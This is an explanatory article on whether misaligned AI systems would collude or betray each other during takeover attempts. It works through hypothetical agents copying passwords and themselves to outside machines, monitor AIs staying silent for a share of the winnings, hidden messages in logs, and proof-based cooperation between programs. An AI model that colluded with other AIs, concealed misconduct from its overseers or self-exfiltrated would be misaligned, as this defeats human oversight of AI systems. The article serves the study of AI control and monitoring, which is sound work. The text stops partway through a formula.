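# Collusion and betrayal among misaligned AIs in takeover attempts

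## What it means for AIs to attempt a takeover together

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over human affairs and humans cannot take it back. A takeover attempt is a deliberate effort by AI systems to gain such control, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers and regulators mostly discuss takeovers as part of the broader problem of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

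*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow or correct them. In the active form, which includes takeover attempts, AI systems work around human oversight or against it. An attempt might involve a single AI or many, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for both. If an attempt requires several AIs, or if other AIs could notice it, its success depends a good deal on whether those others go along with it or reveal it.

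Discussions of AI takeover usually concern misaligned AIs, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment alone is not enough to make an AI part of a takeover attempt. The essay *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking* counts an AI as taking part only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring a takeover about. The essay also assumes that the AI chooses rationally, so the attempt must have some realistic chance of success from the AI's position. By this standard, an AI that breaks into a server to cheat on a test is misbehaving, perhaps seriously, but is not attempting a takeover. A misaligned AI could also scheme, which means hiding its aims and behaving well so that it can act on those aims later. Such an AI might show no sign of misalignment until an attempt looked likely to work.

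As of November 2026, no takeover attempt has come to light. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems were not capable enough to pose loss-of-control risks, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In July, OpenAI's AIs were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI called the attack an unintended by-product of the AIs' efforts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. If OpenAI is right, the attack does not count as a takeover attempt.

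The experimental evidence is also limited. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that appear in accounts of how AIs might escape control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It covers systems released up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and none of the studies gave strong reason to think its findings would hold outside the experimental setting.

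Some people have speculated about less obvious attempts. After a run of technology outages in the United States in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on an unnamed expert's theory that advanced AI was overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence and that investigations pointed to separate faults, such as a router installation in the Federal Aviation Administration's case. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) also considered the outages probably unconnected.

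### Why an attempt might involve several AIs

A model is one set of weights, the numerical values a system acquires in training. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own task and context (the text and data it works from). An agent is an instance that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps and with little human direction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of instances. Even a takeover attempt by "one AI", meaning one model, could therefore involve a great many instances, which would not automatically know what the others were doing.

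AI instances attempting a takeover might need one another because each has only part of the necessary access. For example, an instance that maintains a company's servers may be unable to reach the systems that train the next model, and an instance that can reach those systems may not know of any outside computers that could run a stolen copy. A swarm is a large group of agents that communicate and divide work among themselves.

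The AIs might also need to act at about the same time. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines a world in which AIs already run warehouses, write most code and make most trades. He argues that a single misbehaving AI is not generally a problem there, because the other AIs would oppose it or flag it for humans. Trying to take over is reasonable for any one AI only if the others will try too, a situation he compares to a revolt or coup. An AI that acts too early fails alone and may put humans on guard against the others.

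Some AIs could affect a takeover attempt just by witnessing it and either reporting it or staying silent. In Christiano's scenario, humans no longer understand many domains well enough to check them, and AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A monitor is an AI assigned to review another AI's actions and flag misconduct. If it knowingly keeps quiet, it may help an attempt as much as an accomplice who steals a password. Hammond and colleagues note that many promising approaches to building safe AI rely on AIs not cooperating with each other, and AI monitoring is an obvious example. An AI far more capable than everything around it might not need help or worry about being reported, so collusion matters most when no AI has such a lead.

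Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. More precisely, AIs collude when they cooperate, by action or by silence, in a way the humans responsible for them did not intend and would forbid. Collusion can be open, although in business the word usually implies secrecy. Agents that planned a break-in where their operators could read every message would still be colluding. AIs can also collude tacitly, without communicating, if each acts as the other would wish.

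This makes collusion hard to tell apart from correlated behaviour, where AIs act alike because they share weights, training or surroundings, not because they agreed to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats the distinction as the fundamental challenge in AI monitoring. Shared training data or similar designs can make AIs look coordinated when they are not, and investigators may find nothing like the meeting minutes that expose a human cartel. If two monitors pass an agent's suspicious log, they may be protecting the agent or may have the same blind spot.

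### Join, stay silent, refuse or betray

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its servers. The agent begins to misuse its access. It copies passwords to a machine outside the company, as a first step towards running copies of itself where nobody can shut them down. A monitor reads the agent's log and understands what the entries mean. (A monitor that fails to understand them is not choosing anything.)

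The monitor could join the attempt, for instance by deleting the entries that show the copying. It could stay silent and mark the log as normal. It could refuse to take part but tell no one. For example, if the agent had left a note asking it to delete the entries, it would leave them in place and raise no alarm. Or it could betray the attempt by reporting, exposing or obstructing it, whether from self-interest or from principle. This is betrayal only from the agent's standpoint, since the company would see the monitor as doing its job.

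Refusal matters more in some roles than in others. An agent whose access is essential to an attempt can stop it by declining to help. A monitor contributes mainly by not reporting what it sees, so if it stays silent but refuses to do anything more, it barely hinders the attempt and leaves the humans no better informed. Writers disagree about whether misaligned AIs would tend to cooperate. Some expect them to do so because they share an interest in opposing human control, while others expect their rival aims to prevent it.

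### Degrees of kinship

Whether a monitor reports an agent or stays silent may depend on how closely it resembles the agent. Copies of one model are the most alike. They have the same weights and so, to the extent that weights fix an AI's aims, the same aims, though each copy has its own task and context. Hammond and colleagues describe a form of reasoning that could lead copies to cooperate even without a common aim. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player facing a near-duplicate of itself might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. A monitor that was a copy of the agent could likewise treat its own silence as a sign that other copies would stay silent too.

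Different models from one developer are less closely related. Their weights differ, but they have often learned from overlapping data by similar methods, so the same flaw in training could give them similar unintended aims. Christiano's main worry is that all the most capable AIs might end up with the same problem at once.

A company that wants an independent monitor might look first to a rival developer's models, which have the least in common with its own. But even models with different goals could cooperate. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises the possibility that an AI would help another AI with different goals take over if it were confident enough of being repaid.

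### When a self-interested monitor reports

For a monitor that cares only about its own payoff, a simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. The monitor gains r by reporting. If it stays silent, the attempt succeeds with probability p, and the monitor then gains w, its share of the winnings. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, humans discover the silence, and the monitor loses c, perhaps because they retrain it or shut it down. The expected value of silence is the sum of these two outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the monitor reports when

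r > p·w − (1 − p)·c

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor gains r = 8 by reporting the agent. If it stays silent, it gains w = 50 if the takeover succeeds and loses c = 5 if it fails. At a 10% chance of success, silence is worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 8, so the monitor reports. At a 40% chance, silence is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 5 = 17, so it keeps quiet. The monitor does better by staying silent once the chance of success, p, exceeds (r + c)/(w + c), which here is 13/55, or about 24%. Its aims are the same in both cases, so whether it reports depends on how likely it thinks the agent is to succeed.

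The company can try to move the switching point. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes coup-proofing, in which "watchdog" AIs are rewarded for convincingly showing that other AIs attempted something unacceptable. This depends on humans being able to verify the accusations. If the company believed only half of all true reports, the expected reward in the example would fall from 8 to 4, and the monitor would stop reporting once p passed about 16%. Penalties have a different weakness, because the monitor incurs them only if the attempt fails. At p = 0.4, the company would have to raise c from 5 to more than 20 to get the monitor to report.

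The rule also treats p as fixed, but p depends partly on what other AIs do. Christiano describes two stable situations. In one, each AI expects the others to side with the humans, so an attempt looks hopeless and none of them makes one. In the other, each AI expects the rest to join an attempt, so nothing deters it from joining too. A war that weakened human oversight, or a few early defections that made human control look weak, could cause a shift from the first situation to the second. He presents this as speculative.

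*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar tipping point in a theoretical model of which AI variants survive as people copy, modify and retire them. When the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, detection becomes less likely as misaligned variants become more common. Misaligned variants die out if their share is below a certain level, and take over the AI population if it is above that level.

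A monitor that reports on principle would ignore the rule and report at any value of p. A monitor that shares the agent's aims, as a copy might, could value success far more than an outsider would. If w were 200 instead of 50, the monitor in the example would stay silent once the chance of success rose above about 6%.

### Where an attempt can stop

An attempt fails partway if humans or other AIs stop it after the AIs involved have begun to act in the world but before they have secured control. It can end before any harm is done, as in the running example if the monitor reports the copied passwords and the company changes them before the agent has used them. It can also end after limited harm, if the agent has used the passwords to damage or steal data but the company contains it. Or it can end after the agent has gained a lasting foothold, such as copies running on outside machines that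 the company cannot find, but cannot gain control of anything larger.

Nobody has reported a foothold of that kind in a takeover attempt, but some people have forecast one. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

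The three stopping points resemble the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), which grades loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. An attempt that stops after limited harm would often be a deviation, and one that leaves a foothold could become bounded loss of control. Strict loss of control matches none of the stopping points, because an attempt that caused it would not have failed partway.

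A failure partway may serve as a warning shot, visibly alerting people to a danger before it becomes irreversible. An attempt that stops before any harm gives the least damaging warning but also the easiest to overlook, particularly if the company treats it as an ordinary security fault. Waiting for a clearer sign is risky because, if the agent's chance of success, p, rises as it gains ground, a self-interested monitor that would have reported the first copied password may keep quiet about the foothold.

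## The view that misaligned AIs would collude against humans

Some writers on AI risk expect misaligned AIs to side with one another against humans, even if the AIs want quite different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, predict that AIs smart enough to matter will "likely collude". The prediction appears in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*

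They are arguing against a fallback plan. If developers cannot make any one AI trustworthy, they might set several AIs to watch each other and reward any that informs on another. AIs that do not share human aims probably do not share each other's either, so none of them would have much reason to protect the rest. Thane Ruthenis attacks the same plan in the essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.)

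People who expect misaligned AIs to collude against humans start from the claim that these AIs would all gain by ending human control. Some add that many AIs will be too alike to count as separate parties, and that AIs that do differ could learn to trust each other without anyone to enforce their deals.

### A common interest in ending human control

Two AIs with incompatible aims can both gain when humans lose control. For example, one AI might want computers for proving theorems and another might want them for playing chess against itself. While humans are in charge, each might get 1% of the world's computers. If the two seized all the computers and split them evenly, each would have 50%. They might quarrel over the split, but any split that gives each of them more than 1% leaves both better off.

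Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fallback plan to a city of sociopaths with a few children in charge. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which helps the children, who also pay anyone who informs on a plot from a chest of treasure. This lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The children's payment corresponds to r, the gain from reporting in the monitor's decision rule from the previous section. Humans would pay r out of resources that a successful takeover would capture, so they cannot offer a monitor more than the AIs could seize, though their offer may be more certain.

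Developers hope that AIs will help them work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human that does what humans want. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the pressure to collude to peak just before this work is finished, because if it succeeded, the misaligned AIs that had helped with it would never get another chance to take over. A monitor that reports a plot early might still join a better one later, but reporting one at that point means giving up its last chance at w, its share of the winnings.

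Humans could try to join the bargain. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk that they attack humanity. An AI that can earn and keep things under human law has less to gain by overthrowing it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI property rights would protect humans. They say AIs might well respect each other's property, but people do not consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and one AI need not think less of another for robbing humans. On their view, humans would keep what they own only while AIs had something to lose by taking it. Salib's proposal is therefore most promising for AIs that still need human courts, workers and power stations, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly thinking of AIs that do not.

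The AIs would still have to divide the proceeds. Ruthenis suggests that they could build a successor, a new AI whose values combine theirs, and hand it everything. If two AIs rank outcomes by the functions U₁ and U₂, the successor would maximise

λ·U₁ + (1 − λ)·U₂

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two would have to negotiate. Humans could not join this deal, because people who had not solved the alignment problem could not check whether the successor gave their values any weight. One of the AIs could help them check, but it would then have to share with another party.

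The number of AIs sharing the prize also affects whether a monitor reports. In the previous section's example (r = 8, w = 50 and c = 5), the monitor stayed silent once the chance of success passed about 24%. If the 50 was half of a prize worth 100, splitting that prize among five AIs instead of two would reduce the monitor's share to 20, and it would stay silent only if the chance of success was above 13/25, or 52%. With 13 or more AIs, a share would be worth less than the reward for reporting, so the monitor would report even if the takeover was certain to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object to the size of the prize, since they think the AIs would be competing for the resources of the universe. With a prize of 10,000 split five ways, the monitor would stay silent at any chance of success above 1%. But the larger prize would tempt an AI only if it wanted something on that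 scale, and an AI that only wanted good marks for its current task would have little use for those resources.

Ruthenis thinks ordinary history already supports this view. For example, oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population together. He thinks this happens because the powerful can talk to each other faster and more fully than they can talk to the weak, so the deals they reach tend to suit them and leave the weak out. He imagines a tribe that two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help each nation against the other. The colonisers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet constantly, understand each other's hints, and soon learn what the offer is. They use it as a bargaining chip in their other disputes, and eventually make each other a better offer than the tribe could.

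A commenter on the essay objects that rival colonial powers competed and fought, with very little cooperation, and that local peoples took sides. Ruthenis asks how often the colonised ended up better off, especially by playing both sides. The commenter answers that outcomes varied a good deal. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, and the choice of ally probably mattered.

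The reply only partly answers the objection, which still weakens the essay. Whether the colonised benefited is a separate question from whether the colonisers stayed united, and a takeover attempt can fail because the AIs turn on each other even if humans gain nothing else from the conflict. The reply does give humans a reason not to rely on rivalry between AIs, since an AI that betrays one attempt may be doing so to make way for its own.

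The same commenter argues that some AIs would be partly aligned and would naturally form a coalition around humanity. Misaligned AIs might band together in response, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Ruthenis concedes that he had not addressed the strongest argument of this kind. But such a coalition could form only if aligned and misaligned AIs existed at the same time, and some researchers doubt that they will.

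### Copies as a single party

Since about 2020, some AI safety researchers have argued that nearly all of the most advanced AIs will be aligned, or nearly all will be misaligned in similar ways. Part of the argument is economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent the model than to train their own. A rival that does train its own will probably imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers may also use one generation of AIs to help build the next, and a misaligned generation could pass on its aims, deliberately or not.

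If this is right, humans facing a takeover attempt would have few aligned AIs to help them, and the misaligned AIs would have little to negotiate. Copies with a common aim would not need to divide what they gained, since whichever copy won would do what the others wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares call instances that work towards the same end "pieces of the same AI", although they regard this as largely a matter of wording. Whether the copies would also wait and act together, giving humans no warning shot, is a separate dispute. If the first highly capable AI turned out to be aligned, its copies and imitators probably would be too, leaving no misaligned AIs to collude.

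Critics reply that AIs can be alike in some ways but not others. Two companies might start from the same model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on different data for different jobs. If aims depend on fine-tuning, a model trained for customer service and one trained for hacking could have different aims. Supporters of the sameness argument expect fine-tuning mostly to direct a general system at a task without changing its ultimate aims. The price of computing power does not settle this disagreement about how training shapes aims.

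Even exact copies of a model could have conflicting interests. For example, each copy might want a high score for its own session. Philosophers call such a preference indexical, because what it refers to depends on who holds it. Similarly, two people can clash because each wants the last seat on a train. Developers often train models by scoring individual sessions, so a model could plausibly have this kind of aim. Copies might bargain over their scores, but as separate parties, they would need a reason to trust each other.

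A more practical question is whether an instance would give up some of its human overseers' approval so that another instance gets more. If so, a monitor might accept a worse record to let another instance's sabotage through. Instances might also help each other pass tests designed to catch them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agents that ended their own runs to get information for others, though an agent can do this without wanting a takeover.

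Training could make AI instances more or less inclined to help each other. If instances never interact, one that spends effort raising another's score will lower its own, so training should discourage such help. But companies want AIs that work well in teams and may train them to help each other. They could set up an internal market in which instances pay each other for assistance, which would reward honesty without requiring any concern for the other party. Or they could have human overseers credit instances for helping others.

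A cruder method would give each instance a small share of its teammates' reward, say 3%. A monitor that gains 8 by reporting a teammate would then lose overall only if the report reduced the teammate's reward by more than 8/0.03, or about 267. So a small shared reward would still leave monitors with reason to report most misconduct. The greater danger is that training teaches a general habit of looking after other instances, which leads the monitor to protect them far more than a 3% share would justify. AIs could pick up this habit without scheming, simply because their developers wanted good teammates.

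### Trust without an enforcer

AIs with different aims, or with indexical ones, would need some assurance that their partners would not betray them. They could not take a broken agreement about a takeover to court. The difficulty resembles the prisoner's dilemma, and Duclaux and colleagues model collusion in this way for cases where each AI is tempted to report the other. With their payoffs, the game looks like this (the first number in each cell is AI A's payoff):

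| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A reports** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI gets 1 more by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and get 0. If both had stayed silent, each would have got 2. If the AIs play only once, neither can punish the other later.

Game theorists have found a way around this for computer programs. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 proposal that both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by being the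 only one to switch, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

Cooperation of this kind breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code. That program behaves as before, but the other no longer recognises it as a copy and defects.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier method. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it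 and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system that FairBot searches can itself prove that P is true if P is provable. By Löb's theorem, any suitable formal system that can prove this can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, so each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Real programs have limited time, but Barasz and colleagues note that versions that search only for proofs up to a set length reach the same result if that limit is high enough.

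FairBot also cooperates with a program that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore cooperates only when it must do so to get the other program to cooperate. In a takeover plot, an AI that worked like PrudentBot would keep its word to a partner that could retaliate, but betray one that would stay silent no matter what.

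### Why today's AIs cannot rely on this

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and note that the programs' searches for proofs might take impossibly long. Each program must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run. They leave open how three agents that can read each other's code would agree to divide a prize. That problem is much closer to dividing the proceeds of a takeover than the two-player game is.

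Current neural networks do not meet these conditions. Even if an AI had access to another model's weights, it would have no known way to prove from them what the model would do when offered a share in a takeover. Usually it would not have the weights and could only send the other model questions. Even identical weights would not guarantee identical behaviour, because an instance's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on what it has read.

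Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when programs get only partial information about each other. In the most important case, a player can change what its program does without changing anything the other player sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, leaving aside strategies that involve randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. Questioning a model does not necessarily solve the problem, because the model can give reassuring answers and behave differently when the stakes are real. AIs plotting together would have the same difficulty as human developers dealing with AIs that can recognise a test.

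In simulations with a library of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that better information generally allowed more cooperation. When each program could read the other's exact code, every population they simulated from a random start evolved towards full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also stable. The researchers chose programs suited to this kind of reasoning, so the simulations are better evidence about how information affects cooperation than about how often real AIs would cooperate.

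AIs that cannot read each other could still write programs that they can both read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that code can be inspected in a way that "opaque neural weights" cannot. Their paper, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understood 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced nearly all the meaningful names in the code. In a separate experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other, and those instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Two AIs might use a program they can both read to divide stolen computing power. It would bind them only if it controlled the computers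 and neither AI could switch it off, and it would not show either of them what the other was planning elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more capable AIs to overcome these limits. Such AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly oversee the making of a third AI that they all trusted. But redesigning a mind or training a new one takes computing power and privacy, and misaligned AIs might have neither until humans had lost control. Ruthenis accepts that the AIs could not build their successor while humans were still around, and that each might try to rig it in its own favour. He thinks they would still reach an agreement, as humans sometimes do with treaties, perhaps with help from cryptography. Even so, the AIs could verify the deal only after the attack, so they would have to trust each other during it, when any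 one of them could still report the rest.

Ruthenis argues that AIs could also collude without inspecting each other. The better AIs become at reasoning, he says, the more alike their reasoning will be, because for any situation and set of goals there is a best thing to do. A very capable AI could therefore predict the others by looking at how it reasons itself. If it decided to conspire and share fairly, it could expect them to decide the same, without communicating. Humans reason differently, so the deal would leave them out. This extends the previous section's reasoning about near-duplicates to AIs that are similar only in how well they reason. It is the most speculative part of his case, and Barasz and colleagues call an older version of the idea controversial in decision theory.

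### A copy's attack and a rival's attack

The case for collusion is strongest if, in the running example, the agent that takes the passwords is a copy of the monitor and both want the same state of the world. The monitor then doesn't need to negotiate or get a promise from the agent, because the agent's success would give the monitor what it wants. It only has to mark the log as normal. It will do this only if it recognises that the agent shares its aim and thinks the log is real rather than a test by the company.

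If each copy instead puts its own session first, the monitor needs the agent to reward it for colluding. Being a copy of the agent helps the monitor judge how likely that is. If the monitor knows that, in the agent's place, it would break a promise of reward after a successful takeover, it has good reason to think the agent would too.

Now suppose that the agent is a rival developer's model with different aims. The common interest in ending human control may remain, but the monitor has little insight into the agent and has to guess whether it will share the winnings. Call the probability that it will q, and assume that the monitor gets nothing if the agent cheats. The monitor then reports when

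r > p·q·w − (1 − p)·c

and stays silent once the chance of success, p, exceeds (r + c)/(q·w + c). With the earlier figures and complete trust, that was about 24%. If the monitor thinks the agent is as likely to cheat as to pay, it is 13/30, or about 43%. At q = 0.2 it is about 87%, and below q = 0.16 the monitor reports even an attempt that is certain to succeed. Distrust can thus do as much to make a monitor report as a larger reward would.

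The two AIs may also have little opportunity to build trust. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay points out that developers can run an AI as a service that answers one request and then forgets it. Such an AI does not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and it may have no computing time to spare for imaginary negotiations. Many monitors could work this way, since they only need to read a log and return a verdict. Ruthenis argues, about supervision in general, that AIs could hide messages in ordinary text through slightly odd phrasing or programming habits. The agent's log could then carry its offer to the monitor. He asks how developers would know that the first hidden message a monitor read was not a convincing argument for turning against them. But the monitor would still have to believe the offer, and hiding the agent's promise would not make it easier to enforce.

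The case for collusion is weakest for AIs of roughly present ability from different developers, early in a takeover attempt, because they cannot verify each other's intentions, the chance of success is low, and humans still control what the AIs would be trying to seize. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this helps much, because an AI monitor has to be smart enough to see through the tricks of the AI it watches but not so smart that it becomes dangerous itself. Using AIs as monitors works only if some AIs fall between those limits, and the range would narrow as the AIs that need watching became more capable.

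## The view that many misaligned AIs would break ranks

Other writers doubt that misaligned AIs could stay united. In their view, an AI that hopes to take over faces threats from other AIs as well as humans, and reporting a rival is often the easiest way to get rid of it. Some think humans can arrange the work of AIs so that collusion rarely succeeds. Others think many misaligned AIs would betray each other even without that, because each wants to end up in charge. A misaligned monitor that catches another AI copying passwords might therefore still report it.

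### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer and early theorist of nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that humans could safely use AIs they do not trust. He considers AIs that are far more capable than people and might give deceptive answers to pursue their own aims. He says that whether such AIs could collude depends on their circumstances, which designers largely control. He recalls that in about 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

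Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it:

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | few AIs have to take part | many AIs have to take part |
| **Defectors** | the plan works without everyone | a single defector can ruin it |
| **Likeness** | the AIs share histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
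| **Contact** | any AI can message any other | information flows through a few narrow channels |
| **Repetition** | the AIs deal with each other often and see what the others do | each makes one decision and sees little |
| **Shared knowledge** | they all know the facts above, and know that the others know | they lack this common picture |

Competition authorities already use some of these conditions against human cartels. In an open auction, firms that have agreed on their bids can see when one of them breaks the agreement and punish it at once. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that in a sealed-bid auction, a firm can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. Similarly, a monitor that can report to humans in private could betray the other AIs before they notice.

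Drexler thinks companies have ordinary commercial reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion. Suppose the company in the running example wants a plan for upgrading its servers. It could have several different AIs propose competing plans and have others look for faults in them. Humans would choose a plan, agents with narrow tasks would carry it out, and further AIs would check the results. Competition would improve the plans, and the critics would catch accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. An AI that wanted to slip in a dangerous step would need every critic that understood the step to keep quiet. If the AIs kept no memory between jobs, it could not reward or punish those critics later.

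Companies can also have commercial reasons to deploy AIs in ways that make collusion easier. One model is cheaper to maintain than six, and companies often want agents that remember earlier work and communicate freely with each other.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* cites a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. But those agents were setting prices. They could collude just by keeping prices high, and had little to lose if another agent undercut them, so the result is only weak evidence of how AIs would behave in a takeover attempt.

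Adding AIs does not always make collusion harder, either. Each extra AI is another possible informer if a plot needs all of them, but if it needs any five out of a hundred, a larger group gives the plotters more candidates. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle has a better chance of finding enough allies for a coup. A company that adds monitors therefore gains most if each one can expose a plot by itself.

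Copies of one model are a particular problem for Drexler's approach because they are so alike. A company could give the agreement of ten copies no more weight than one copy's answer. It could also deny the copies a shared clock, which would make it hard for them to act at the same moment, and restart a saved copy many times in slightly different circumstances to see whether its answers stayed consistent.

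### Whether more intelligent AIs could get around the conditions

Sceptics such as Yudkowsky think that sufficiently intelligent AIs would defeat such arrangements. If humans set twenty much smarter AIs to watch each other, and all twenty would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, the humans should not be sure that they have forced the AIs into mutual betrayal. Each AI could predict the others from its own reasoning, as Ruthenis also suggests, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

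This objection is strongest against the idea that conflicting aims will stop AIs from colluding. Conflicting aims would reliably do that only if one AI's gain were always another's loss, and developers cannot yet set aims precisely enough to ensure this. Rewarding AIs for catching each other might give them opposed aims, or it might only make them act like opponents while the rewards continue.

The objection also implies that limited contact and repetition matter less, at least for very capable AIs. An AI that can predict its partners doesn't need to hear from them and has less need to punish them later. But its intelligence may not help much if it doesn't know which systems will check its work, how their developers trained them or what they have seen. Current language models do have a good deal of shared knowledge to reason from, because they learned from much of the same text.

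The objection is weaker against the condition about defectors. An AI can reasonably cooperate whenever enough of the others probably will, provided the plot can survive a few betrayals. But if one report is enough to stop the plot, each AI has to be confident that no other AI that knows of it will report it. A company therefore still has good reason to keep monitors from knowing about each other and to make sure that any one of them can raise the alarm.

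Drexler questions whether the AIs would have anything to gain from a takeover. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that people can use advanced intelligence without making it an entity with its own purposes. An AI that has learned to answer questions extremely well might not care what happens after it answers. Such an AI could still be wrong or misleading, but it would have nothing to gain from a takeover. The argument applies less clearly to agents that pursue goals over many steps, which are the AIs most likely to be in a position to attempt a takeover.

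The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Supporters of Drexler's approach say he only has to show that some arrangement would prevent collusion, while anyone who rejects the approach must show that AIs would collude under every possible arrangement. That is a fair answer to people who call collusion inevitable, but it is less useful to a company that has already chosen its monitors and needs to know whether they would collude.

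Some sceptics accept that humans could keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but doubt that this would achieve much before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answers that the weaker AIs could help prepare defences. Some would search for ways to attack inside closed simulations while others looked for ways to stop those attacks, and humans could build the best defences before a hostile AI appeared. The sceptics also worry about having AIs watch each other. An AI must think about deception and other minds to catch deception, and a developer might prefer a powerful AI that had never learned to do either.

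### Rivals that cannot afford to wait

Another argument for expecting betrayal does not depend on how humans arrange AIs. It assumes that each misaligned AI wants to use as much of the world as it can for its own purpose, and that these purposes are incompatible. Every new AI is then a future competitor. An AI that waits may become better able to defeat humans, but it may also face more rivals afterwards. If P is its chance of defeating humans at time t, N is the number of AIs competing to rule afterwards, and each has an equal chance, then its chance of ending up in charge is

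S(t) = P(t)/N(t)

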